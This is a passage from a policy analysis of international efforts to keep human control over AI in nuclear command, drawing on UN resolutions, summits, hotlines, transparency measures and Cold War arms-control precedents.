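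None of these statements explained how human control works in practice, which was the harder part of paragraph 2. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* presents the resolution as a valuable platform for continuing dialogue. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) is less hopeful, describing it as a cautious step held back by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons. Judging by the resolution's first year, the second assessment seems more accurate.

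It is unclear whether the assembly adopted a successor in late 2026. The agenda item allowed states to propose one but did not require them to. Press reports on the committee's autumn session dealt mainly with Japan's annual disarmament resolution, which passed by 150 votes to 7 with 25 abstentions, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). The reports mention no new text on AI in nuclear command, but this is weak evidence that there was none, because the committee handles about 60 drafts a year and newspapers report very few of them.

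### The NPT conference of 2026

A shared statement in the final document of an NPT review conference would have the agreement of all five recognised nuclear weapon states, because the conference adopts that document by consensus. But the 2026 conference ended in May without agreeing on a final document, according to Jiji Press. It was the third in a row to fail to do so, after those of 2015 and 2022.

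The conference therefore left no agreed language on AI, whatever its drafts contained. The consensus rule also means that a sentence on human control can fail even if nobody objects to it. In 2022, Russia blocked the final document because of passages about the Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, so the rest of the draft was not adopted either. If the usual five-year interval holds, the next chance for an agreed NPT text will come in 2031.

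### The appeal by the ban treaty's members

On 4 December 2026 the 75 parties to the ban treaty ended their first review conference by appealing to all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. They warned that AI in nuclear command, control, communication and early warning systems could raise the risks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026). Mentioning early warning explicitly improves on resolution 80/23, which doesn't specify whether "command, control and communications" includes early-warning satellites and radars.

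All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference. It drew 26 countries that have signed the treaty but not ratified it, and 46 observers. Together with the 75 parties, they made up about three-quarters of the UN's members. Mexico again helped to press the issue. Karim (2026) reports in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* that Mexican diplomat Braulio Fausto spoke about the risks of AI in nuclear weapons systems at a forum held around the conference, where participants also heard that AI could leave leaders less time to defuse a crisis.

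Melissa Parke, an abolition campaigner, argued that the conference had influenced the nuclear powers despite the boycott. She noted that Britain had opened an inquiry about veterans of its nuclear tests the week before, and that France had just expanded its compensation law for test victims. The timing is suggestive, but both governments had faced demands from victims for decades. A government can also compensate people for past tests without changing its forces, so these examples provide little evidence about whether it would accept advice on its command system.

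Some opponents of nuclear weapons find it awkward to ask for human control, since this can imply that the weapons are acceptable when people are in charge. Zimbabwe's delegate, explaining a vote for resolution 80/23, said the resolution was no licence to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. The resolution addresses the concern by including the phrase "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" in each of its first three operative paragraphs. The phrase reassures states that want abolition but reinforces the other states' distrust of the text.

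### The American declaration and its missing sentence

In February 2023 the United States published a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy and invited other governments to endorse it. The first version listed 12 practices, one of which repeated the allies' 2022 wording on human control over informing and executing nuclear decisions. After consulting other governments, the State Department issued a revised version in November 2023 that listed ten measures and omitted the sentence on nuclear decisions.

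The most likely reason is that most of the countries the United States hoped to recruit have no nuclear weapons, so they would have had nothing to carry out under the sentence. Some may also have disliked a text that seemed to treat nuclear use as a normal military activity. The United States still supported the principle. In 2024 it endorsed the same formula in Seoul and agreed on the narrower sentence in Lima.

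The revised text still has some bearing on nuclear command. It calls for states to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and resist automation bias. It also calls for safeguards, such as being able to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. A warning-centre officer with this training would be better prepared to reject a false alarm than one whose government had only promised to keep him in the loop. The declaration would do more for nuclear safety if it kept the training provision and restored the deleted sentence.

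By late 2024 the declaration had 58 endorsers, including Britain and France but not China or Russia. They agreed to release "appropriate information" about how they carry out the measures. The text sets no format or deadline, so it is hard to say that any endorser has failed to report.

### Three summits on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The number of endorsers fell sharply at the third summit.

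| Summit | Text | States that endorsed it at the time | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 20 principles | 35 of 85 attending | No | No |

The Seoul Blueprint is the most important of the three for nuclear weapons, because it restored the sentence that the Political Declaration had dropped. The endorsers added that this did not affect the ultimate goal of a world without nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States endorsed the Blueprint. China took part in the summit but did not endorse it, and the organisers had not invited Russia.

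Two months later, China accepted the narrower sentence in Lima. It may have refused the Blueprint because of the broad nuclear wording, or because of one of the document's many points on other military uses of AI. Either way, China agreed to a standalone sentence on nuclear decisions after refusing a larger package that included one.

The principles from A Coruña included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessment, testing and training. Reuters quoted the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, as saying that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible limits but feared restricting themselves while their adversaries did not. His description fits drones and targeting software, where armed forces expect faster machines to give them an advantage. The dilemma is much weaker for nuclear launches, because most leaders would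 rather keep that decision themselves even if a rival handed it to a machine.

A code covering all military AI can therefore lose support for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons. A government that wants freedom to develop autonomous drones will reject the whole code, and may then seem reluctant to promise human control of nuclear use. Negotiators who want the nuclear principle to survive would do better to put it in a separate text.

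### How a voluntary code can require reports

The Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation, which took effect in November 2002, is voluntary but still sets regular tasks for the more than 140 states that subscribe to it. They also promise restraint in developing, testing and deploying ballistic missiles that can carry weapons of mass destruction, but this general promise has stopped no known missile programme. India, for instance, joined in 2016 and has continued to test long-range missiles.

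Each year, subscribers to the code send a declaration that outlines their policies on ballistic missiles and space launchers and gives the number and general class of those they launched the previous year. They also notify one another before launches and test flights, stating the general class of the missile or rocket, the planned time window, the launch area and the direction. Austria collects and circulates the documents, and the subscribers meet every year in Vienna. The code has no inspectors or penalties.

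Even so, compliance was poor at first. The United States gave no launch notices under the code until 2010, and Russia suspended its own in 2008. Many smaller subscribers have missed annual declarations, often because they have no missiles to report. China, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have not joined, so the code covers five of the nine nuclear-armed states. At the UN in October 2025, the European Union was still encouraging countries to join as a step towards trust in the Middle East.

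The Hague Code has two features that the texts on AI lack. It sets a deadline for declarations, so subscribers can see who has failed to send one, even if they cannot check the contents. The declarations also go to other governments and not to the public, which makes it easier to be candid. A code on human control could copy both features. Each year, a government might state which steps of the decision chain require a person to act, whether its policy had changed since the last report and, if so, why. Under such a code, the United States would have had to explain why it dropped the phrase "all actions critical to" in 2026.

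The Hague Code also has an advantage that would be difficult to copy, because anyone with early-warning satellites can detect a missile launched without notice. Satellites can't show whether a government has let software take over its analysts' work, so reports on human control would have to rely mainly on honesty. Their main benefit might be inside the reporting government, where an official would have to find out the facts before signing the report.

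### Do such texts bind only the willing?

The record partly supports critics who say that non-binding texts attract states that would have behaved well anyway. The ban treaty's members gave up nothing by asking for human control, since they have no nuclear weapons. The United States endorsed the 2023 and 2024 texts when they matched its existing policy, and stayed out in 2026, after its AI policy had changed. North Korea, whose law provides for an automatic strike, voted against resolution 80/23 and has endorsed none of the codes.

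But a voluntary code with regular reports can also make willing states a little less afraid that their rivals have secretly automated nuclear decisions, provided that the rivals take part and the states have reason to believe one another. It can do almost nothing about a government that secretly wants to automate, so it is better suited to the launch step, which few governments are tempted to automate, than to warning software.

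Defenders of norms also hope that repeated texts will become law. International courts sometimes treat the General Assembly's resolutions as evidence of what states regard as legally binding. But in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice found that a long series of resolutions declaring their use illegal did not establish a legal rule, partly because many states had voted against them or abstained. Resolution 80/23 has the same weakness, and the states that did not vote for it include all nine whose conduct it is meant to govern.

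A more encouraging precedent dates from October 1963, when the assembly unanimously called on states not to place nuclear weapons in orbit. Less than four years later, the Outer Space Treaty made this a legal obligation. The resolution succeeded largely because the United States and the Soviet Union had already declared that they did not intend to put such weapons in space. Mexico and its partners, by contrast, asked the assembly to make a demand before the nuclear powers had agreed to it. A resolution that repeated only the US-Chinese sentence from Lima would cover much less of the decision chain than resolution 80/23, but the United States and China would find it very awkward to vote against their own words.

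## What can rivals safely show and tell one another?

Rivals can reduce the danger of automation by telling each other about their command systems, even when neither can verify the information. This can correct exaggerated fears, such as General Korobushin's belief that a recording of the president's voice activated American launches. If American officers had explained how people sent launch orders, Soviet engineers would have had one less reason to automate.

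Openness can also help both sides understand terms in the same way. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that in Lima in 2024 the two governments "agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons". But the sentence the governments published mentions only the decision to use the weapons. Defence officials could misread it in the same way, and then feel deceived when they learned of AI in the other side's warning centre.

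A third benefit is that a government can explain an accident before its rival responds. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan. The two armies had a hotline, but Pakistan complained that India had not told it immediately, and India acknowledged the accident only two days later. Pakistan did not retaliate. It might have done so if the same accident had happened during the fighting of May 2025, when it had less than a minute to judge an incoming missile.

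These benefits matter most between states that would rather keep their promises but mistrust each other. In the earlier illustration, a state with vulnerable forces broke its promise once it thought the chance that its rival was secretly cheating was above one in five. Such a state needs only enough information to bring its estimate below one in five, not proof of compliance.

### Doctrine and definitions

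The least revealing thing governments can share is what they mean by human control, including which steps of the decision chain need a person and what that person must do. These explanations describe policy and give away little about equipment, but a rival could still exploit a very precise one. For example, if a state says it would never act on satellite warnings alone, an attacker learns that disabling the state's radars will delay its response.

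The five recognised nuclear weapon states already have a forum for such exchanges, the P5 process, which Britain initiated in 2009. In 2015 the process produced a glossary of nuclear terms, compiled by a working group led by China. The glossary did not change any state's forces, but adding an agreed definition of "human in the loop" would be more useful than most of its existing entries. Gryazin, writing for the European Leadership Network, proposes that the five states develop a common agenda on human control, communication about incidents and the treatment of AI-generated assessments in warning systems.

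In *RevCon Ended Without Consensus. Risk Reduction Did Not* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology makes a simpler request, asking the five to disclose the condition of their existing hotlines, identify the gaps and set dates for fixing them. At the failed NPT conference in May, 50 countries supported a Swiss statement in favour of risk reduction, and even the draft final document endorsed talks on doctrine and crisis communications. The institute also promotes a design called CATALINK, which would connect the leaders of all nuclear-armed states, including the four outside the NPT.

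Two-way talks have a poor recent record, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) recounts. Washington and Moscow held three meetings on strategic stability under President Biden before the United States broke off the dialogue over the invasion of Ukraine. China and the United States met on nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China declined a second meeting because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. The article also reports that the three powers promised in Shenzhen to hold a dialogue. Their statement set out no steps, but in his remarks Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the other two must first make deep cuts in their arsenals. If he left it out deliberately, China has dropped one of its main reasons for staying out of such talks. He also called for mechanisms to prevent and manage crises, according to City News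 Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*.

### Which functions exclude AI

A government could go further and name the nuclear command functions that it does not let AI perform. It might say that no AI system can authorise a launch, write a launch order or send one.

India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. They have exchanged lists of those facilities under the agreement every January since 1992, including years when they were close to war. Neither has any means of checking the other's list, and each has suspected the other of leaving sites out. The exchange survives partly because it is routine and requires little of either country.

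A list of functions that a state closes to AI also reveals something by what it omits. If a state excludes AI from launch orders but doesn't mention satellite warning, a rival will assume that a model reads the satellite data and may work on ways to deceive it. The list is therefore safest when it covers only the steps closest to launch, where most states have nothing to hide. Kimball proposes going further, with military officials reporting regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations and how they limit the risks. Making such a report public would help an attacker choose a target, but a confidential report that described the safeguards and left out the tools would help much less.

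### Fail-safe reviews

In a fail-safe review, a state checks its own nuclear systems for ways an accident, a mistake or an unauthorised person could set off a weapon. The review makes everyone a little safer even if the state keeps the findings secret.

The United States carried out a major review of its nuclear safeguards at the end of the Cold War. In 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney appointed a committee under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. Most of its work remains secret, but by most accounts it led the Navy to add coded controls on its missile submarines. Until then, crews had been physically able to launch without a code from outside. In December 2021 Congress ordered a new independent review of the safety, security and reliability of the weapons and of the command and warning systems, and the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review repeated the commitment. The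 government has not published detailed findings, so outsiders cannot tell how thoroughly the reviewers examined AI.

The Rome Declaration asks other states to do the same. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War adopted it on 16 July 2026 as the *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace*. The assembly started from an encyclical by Pope Leo XIV, but the declaration is the participants' own work and was not issued by the Vatican or any government. Besides a treaty, it calls for longer decision times, crisis communications and fail-safe reviews that would make nuclear forces less vulnerable to "unauthorized control or manipulation by AI", according to the European Leadership Network.

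The phrase covers outside interference better than ordinary error. A warning model can misread sunlight without anyone having manipulated it or taken unauthorised control of it. Gryazin's broader version would have reviewers test whether the safeguards against mistaken use still work once AI is present, whether someone could corrupt the data or the outputs, whether each person's responsibility is clear, and whether people can interrupt an automated process. States should repeat the reviews as the technology changes.

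A summary for other governments could give the date of the review, the questions the reviewers asked and the number of recommendations the government had carried out. Anything more specific is risky, because rivals could exploit faults that engineers have not yet repaired. Reviewers could describe a fault after it is repaired, though even that may suggest where to look for others.

States have occasionally gone further and helped a rival improve its controls. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) describes Cold War cooperation with the Soviet Union on permissive action links, which prevent anyone without the right code from using a weapon. These locks made Americans safer without making Soviet weapons more capable. But techniques that make an AI model more reliable usually make it more useful as well, so RAND suggests that exchanges with China on risk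 management or incident reporting may be safer than technical help.

### Hotlines and incident notices

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode a long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed on a direct link between Washington and Moscow. It carried text, because a written message is less likely to be mistranslated and gives a leader time to think.

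The United States used the hotline to Moscow during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973, according to War on the Rocks. On 8 June 1967 Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and an American carrier sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to explain why they were flying, so that Soviet commanders would not think the United States was entering the war. His message revealed only what Soviet radar could soon have detected.

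The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with dangerous behaviour between American and Soviet warships. In May 1967 an American destroyer had collided with Soviet ships on two successive days. The two navies promised not to simulate attacks on each other's ships, adopted common signals and met every year to go through complaints. Serious incidents fell from more than a hundred a year in the late 1960s to about forty in the early 1980s, according to published estimates. Neither navy had to explain how its weapons worked. Captains could also see whether another ship was pointing its guns at them, an advantage that a similar agreement on AI would lack.

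The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers handle routine business. Since 1988 their watch officers, at the State Department in Washington and the defence ministry in Moscow, have exchanged notices in fixed formats around the clock. In 2013 the governments extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. Three years later Barack Obama used the hotline to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. Such a channel lets a government explain or threaten, and the result depends on the other side. Obama's warning arrived, but it is much harder to say whether it changed anything.

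A notice also has to reach the people who need it. In January 1995 a Norwegian research rocket set off an alarm at a Russian radar station, and the report went up to President Boris Yeltsin. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the information had not reached the radar crew. Specialists disagree about how dangerous the episode was, but a notice about a misbehaving AI system could fail in the same way, especially if it went to a ministry that did not run the warning centre.

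Incident notices reveal more than definitions or summaries because they concern real events. The time between an incident and the notice shows how quickly the sender detects a fault. Under the 1971 agreement, each side must report signs of interference with its warning systems, but an intruder can learn from a report that he has been noticed, or from its absence that he may still be hidden. To reveal less, a state can describe the effect, such as a false alarm that has ended, without saying how it detected the problem.

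### Why Chinese officials may not answer

The United States and China have had an agreement on maritime consultations since 1998 and a military telephone link since 2008, but China has often failed to respond when Washington most wanted to talk. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in April 2001, the American ambassador spent hours trying to reach officials who would not take his calls. China again failed to respond during the balloon incident of 2023.

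Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in The Straits Times, attributes the silence to the structure of the Chinese state. She says junior officers have no authority to take the initiative, and nobody wants to speak to the Americans until the top leadership has agreed on a response, "which may take days if not longer". Better equipment would not solve this problem. A channel that takes days to produce a reply is useless for the first decision when a missile may be half an hour away, though it could still help to end a slow-moving crisis.

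Beijing has also cut off talks to show displeasure. In August 2022 it cancelled the maritime meetings after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Some Chinese experts object to crisis channels in principle. They argue that American ships and aircraft would come closer to China if their commanders felt sure of avoiding an accident, just as a safety belt encourages a reckless driver. The argument has some force at sea, where Washington chooses how close to sail. It is much weaker for faults in warning software, because being able to explain a false missile alarm would not lead any government to risk more of them.

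Military contacts between the United States and China improved in late 2026. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that a working group on crisis communications met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and that naval officers met in Shanghai later that month. Talks between senior commanders had resumed in September after a two-year freeze. The two militaries were also finishing a memorandum on preventing accidents, but disagreements among American officials slowed progress.

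Leaders could shorten the delay by approving a few messages in advance, such as "we have detected a malfunction and are investigating". A duty officer could then send one without waiting for permission. China's leaders would have to trust that officer to recognise a malfunction, but the message would commit them to very little.

### The AI dialogue of 2026

The first official American-Chinese talks on AI risks, held in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials "naturally" see an American proposal to limit any capability as "a trap". The Lima sentence followed six months later. Negotiating it took more than a year in all, according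 to Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, partly because Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere and an agreement would show a difference between Moscow and Beijing.

In September 2026 the Chinese and US governments tried again to discuss AI, this time during trade talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as candid and constructive. After the summit later that month, Washington announced a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November.

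The governments did not define "incident". In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. He said both governments would first need to make their own companies report such events, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Sisson thinks both leaders should be told quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command.

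A channel designed for escaped agents could miss the errors that matter most for nuclear decisions. War on the Rocks mentions a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between the two countries in the spring of 2026, during the American operation against Iran. The article gives no details, so the danger is hard to judge. When software misleads a government's own analysts, nothing crosses a border and no company has anything to report. The government might also be too embarrassed to tell its rival, although a leader who has moved forces because of a false report has a strong reason to explain why.

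Sisson and Jiang published their proposals shortly before the September summit. They had taken part in a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Both proposals would limit attacks on nuclear command and protect important civilian infrastructure, which for Jiang includes energy, finance and healthcare. Jiang also wants a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents. He fears that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. Over the hotline, a government could say that the operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

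A deliberate attacker would say the same thing. The message would be more convincing if it included information that helped the victim block the program, such as the network addresses it was operating from. Sharing this information would reveal some of the sender's secrets. It would also disrupt an attack in progress, so a deliberate attacker would be reluctant to send it.

Specialists disagree on where the official talks should start. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, thinks the most promising early topic is preventing criminals and other non-state groups from misusing AI. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, considers military AI the most tractable, because both governments want to avoid an unintended war. Starting with misuse would reveal less and probably move faster, but it would leave out nuclear command. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*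 (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends a modest exchange of technical practice with export controls off the agenda. Given what happened in Geneva, excluding export controls may be the most important condition.

The November exchange produced little that anyone can examine. Beforehand, Bessent had described a dialogue in Shenzhen for sharing testing methods and creating a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards he announced the leaders' understanding on military AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included it. Neither government seems to have published an account of a separate dialogue session or announced that the alert channel is working.

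In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend keeping such talks going through a standing body modelled on the maritime consultations. They argue that such consultations last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in attending. This advice has limits, since China still cancelled the maritime talks in 2022. The talks later resumed, and an established format probably made that easier.

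### Exercises and visits

In a joint exercise, officers from rival states would work through a fictional false alarm and practise the messages they would send. Each side would learn who speaks for the other, how long the other takes to decide and what evidence convinces its officers. Knowing what convinces them could help an attacker prepare a deception. Using fictional countries and retired officers would reveal less, but the officers who would be on duty in a real alarm would get no practice.

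Visits reveal the most, since a foreign officer in a command post sees its layout, equipment and routine. The best precedent is from the end of 1999, when American and Russian officials worried that computers might misread the year 2000 and produce false missile warnings. A team of Russian officers spent the changeover at an air base in Colorado, watching warning data with American colleagues and ready to call Moscow. The United States gave them processed information in a separate centre, so they did not need to see how the main warning system worked. On New Year's Eve, American sensors detected short-range missiles that Russia was firing in its war in Chechnya, the sort of event the visitors were there to help explain.

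In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed on a permanent centre in Moscow for exchanging warning data, but they never opened it. A temporary version for AI would be easier to arrange. A state replacing its warning software could invite a rival's officers to a separate room for the first few weeks, where they could hear quickly about any false alarm. However, the invitation would reveal the date of the change, and an attacker might see those weeks as an opportunity.

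### Staged disclosures and exposed weaknesses

Sceptics object that a government can stage any of these disclosures. It can publish a definition it ignores, summarise a review that never took place or train a special crew for visitors. The value of a disclosure therefore depends on how much harder it is for a cheating state to make than for an honest one.

Suppose a state sees a 30% chance that its rival is secretly violating a commitment. An honest rival would make a certain disclosure 90% of the time, while a violator would manage it only 40% of the time. After receiving the disclosure, the state should put the chance of a violation at

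(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.12 / 0.75 = 16%.

These numbers are invented, but 16% is below the 20% threshold at which the state in the earlier illustration would break its own promise. If a violator could make the disclosure as easily as an honest state, the estimate would stay at 30%, and the disclosure would be worthless as evidence. Statements of doctrine are close to that case, but they are useful for settling what the words mean.

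Governments are less likely to fake admissions of failure, because they rarely gain by inventing faults in their own warning systems. A record of incident notices that includes some embarrassing ones is therefore more convincing than a series of reassuring summaries. When states share information regularly, a refusal to do so is also informative. In February 2022 Ukraine used the Vienna Document, a European agreement on exchanging military information, to ask Russia to explain its troop movements near the border. Russia did not explain them, which was one more warning of the invasion it began later that month.

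The other objection is that openness exposes weakness, a conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. It weighs most on states with small or vulnerable forces. A government that admits its crews are too few to check every warning tells its enemy when to attack. But refusing disclosure also arouses suspicion. With the same invented numbers, a rival's refusal raises the estimated chance of a violation from 30% to 72%, even though an honest state might refuse simply because it is afraid.

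Rivals can reduce this problem by starting with disclosures that almost any honest state can safely make, such as definitions and a promise that AI cannot send a launch order. The state with the more secure forces can also go first, since it has less to fear from an attack. The United States already publishes more about its nuclear command than China does, and it could release a summary of its fail-safe review without asking for anything in return. This would not persuade a government that expects to be attacked soon. Even a small weakness may be too dangerous for that government to reveal, and it may accept no more than a hotline used only to explain accidents.

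## How could the four instruments be combined?

Earlier arms control often combined pledges, treaties and voluntary openness. Three cases, on tactical nuclear weapons, nuclear tests and biological weapons, ended very differently.

### The matching cuts of 1991

In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials detained Mikhail Gorbachev and tried to seize power. The coup failed within days, but it left President George H. W. Bush worried about who controlled the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons. Three weeks before the coup, he and Gorbachev had signed START, a treaty on long-range weapons that took about nine years to negotiate. It did not cover tactical weapons, the shorter-range weapons held by army units and ships.

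On 27 September, without waiting for another treaty, Bush announced on television that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched tactical weapons, take others off surface ships and attack submarines, and take its bombers off alert. Bidgood and Revill explain in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (2026) that he was ready to do this even if Moscow did nothing. By the end of the next day, the United States had no bombers on alert for the first time in over 30 years, according to Koch's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (2012). Eight days after Bush's speech, Gorbachev announced similar cuts and took 503 long-range missiles off alert.

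NTI estimates that the two sides withdrew perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons from service, the deepest nuclear reductions so far. Koch notes that the American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, though other agreements contributed.

Conditions for the pledges were unusually good. Both countries had largely finished modernising their forces and wanted to save money. Before telling the public, Bush sent a diplomat to brief Gorbachev and then telephoned him. START had helped build the trust that made the pledges believable. The pledges were far quicker than a treaty and covered weapons that START had left out.

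But nobody could check the results. According to Sokov and Potter's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, the United States kept some of its naval cruise missile warheads in storage until it declared them redundant in a 2010 review. Congress has since funded a new nuclear cruise missile for the navy. In its 2018 posture review, the United States accused Russia of violating its 1991 commitments, but the two governments had no agreed procedure for settling the question, and no treaty has since limited these weapons.

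### Test moratoria and the test-ban treaty

The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev halted nuclear tests in 1958 and abruptly resumed them three years later. Ronald Reagan's advisers remembered this when Mikhail Gorbachev stopped testing in August 1985 and invited the United States to join him. Gorbachev had told Reagan only a day before telling the world, and the Soviet Union seemed to have just finished a round of tests. Reagan saw the offer as propaganda. The United States carried out more than 20 tests during the Soviet pause, which lasted 19 months.

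The pause still revived talks on testing. Reagan had responded by inviting Soviet experts to measure an American explosion in Nevada, and in 1988 each country measured one of the other's tests. These measurements helped produce the verification rules that brought the 150-kiloton limit into force in 1990.

Gorbachev announced another one-year moratorium in October 1991, and Yeltsin extended it. This time Congress responded with a law pausing American tests, and the United States has not carried out a nuclear explosion since. Talks on a complete ban began in Geneva in 1994. India blocked the finished text there in August 1996, so Australia took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. This non-binding vote got the treaty past India's veto but could not make any state ratify it. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and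 the treaty has never entered into force.

Its monitoring network operates anyway. More than 300 stations and laboratories around the world monitor for shock waves, sound and radioactive particles, and they detected all six of North Korea's tests. The moratoria gave diplomats time to negotiate, and the unratified treaty's network allowed everyone to notice a large breach of the moratoria. Very small explosions are harder to detect. In 2019 American intelligence officials said Russia was probably conducting some, which Russia denied. The treaty provides for inspections that might settle such a dispute, but only once it is in force.

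States could copy this arrangement for human control by signing a treaty and setting up a body to develop and practise inspections before they ratify it. The body would have much less to build on, because seismometers cannot detect a change in software as they can a nuclear test.

### The renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American research to defence. His scientific advisers had concluded that germs acted slowly, stored poorly and were unpredictable in the field, and the country already had nuclear weapons for retaliation. He kept most chemical weapons, which officials thought more useful.

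Britain had just proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone, while the Soviet Union insisted on banning chemical and biological weapons together. Nixon backed the British approach. By August 1970 American diplomats saw signs that Moscow was changing its mind, and the following spring the Soviet Union submitted a draft treaty on biological weapons. The two superpowers then worked out most of the text between themselves and weakened the British draft considerably, according to Bidgood and Revill. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. It has no inspectors. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

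The United States made its compliance visible. In 1971 it began destroying its stocks and converting its facilities, and the Soviet health minister later accepted an invitation to visit one of them. Soon after signing the convention, however, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that worked on weapons using anthrax, plague and other diseases. The Soviet weapons programme as a whole came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

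Nixon's pledge gave the treaty negotiations momentum, but it did not show what the Soviet Union intended. His openness may not have reassured the Soviet armed forces either. Sergei Rogov, a Russian scholar of American policy, later told Western researchers that the Soviet military would not have believed American assurances whatever the United States did to prove them. For about 17 years the treaty gave other states no way to find evidence of a breach, though it did give them a legal rule to cite once that evidence emerged.

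### The four instruments compared

The table assumes that each instrument is applied to human control of nuclear weapons.

| Instrument | What it constrains | Gain from breaking it | Need for verification | How fast a state can reverse it | What remains if one party leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding treaty | What parties may build and operate | Small for a launch rule, possibly large for limits on warning software | Modest for a launch rule, high for warning software | Months, if it has a notice period | The other parties' duties, in a treaty with several members |
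| Declaratory policy | What officials may plan, if leaders turn it into orders | The same as for a treaty, with a smaller penalty | The same as for a treaty, if rivals rely on it | A day | The other states' pledges, which they have less reason to keep |
| Mutual transparency | What a state can hide | Surprise, or a weakness kept secret | High, unless the information is hard to fake | At once, by not answering | What the parties have already learned |
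| Non-binding code | Training, procedures and reports | Small | Low, because few states rely on it | A day, or gradually by not reporting | The text and the other endorsers |

The gain from cheating depends more on the rule being broken than on the instrument that contains it. A secret launch trigger is worth the same to its owner whether it breaks a treaty or a pledge. A treaty mainly makes the consequences of getting caught more serious and slows down open withdrawal, but not secret withdrawal.

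### A package in five parts

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that cooperative agreements must turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. One way is to combine five measures, each useful even if the next one fails.

Each government could publish the same pledge, such as "No nuclear weapon will launch unless a person who knows the situation at the time has decided to use it and people have acted by hand to carry out that decision." Governments would not have to negotiate a treaty first, and any later change of wording would be easy to notice.

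The governments should agree on the sentence in private, as the experience of 1985 suggests. In an annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, recommends letting countries outside the rivalry lead, because the United States, Russia and China tend to oppose one another's ideas. But Mexico led the work on resolution 80/23 and did not win over the nuclear powers. A third country might do better by hosting private drafting sessions.

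**A shared definition** would be a short list of examples that do or do not count as a human decision. A president's choice of a response months in advance, left to a machine to carry out, would not count. The list would also have to address the case of an officer ordered to launch as soon as certain conditions are met. It could stay short because it would cover only the launch. Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states also identify which attributes of AI systems they find destabilising. Those attributes could form a separate list for discussing warning and advice.

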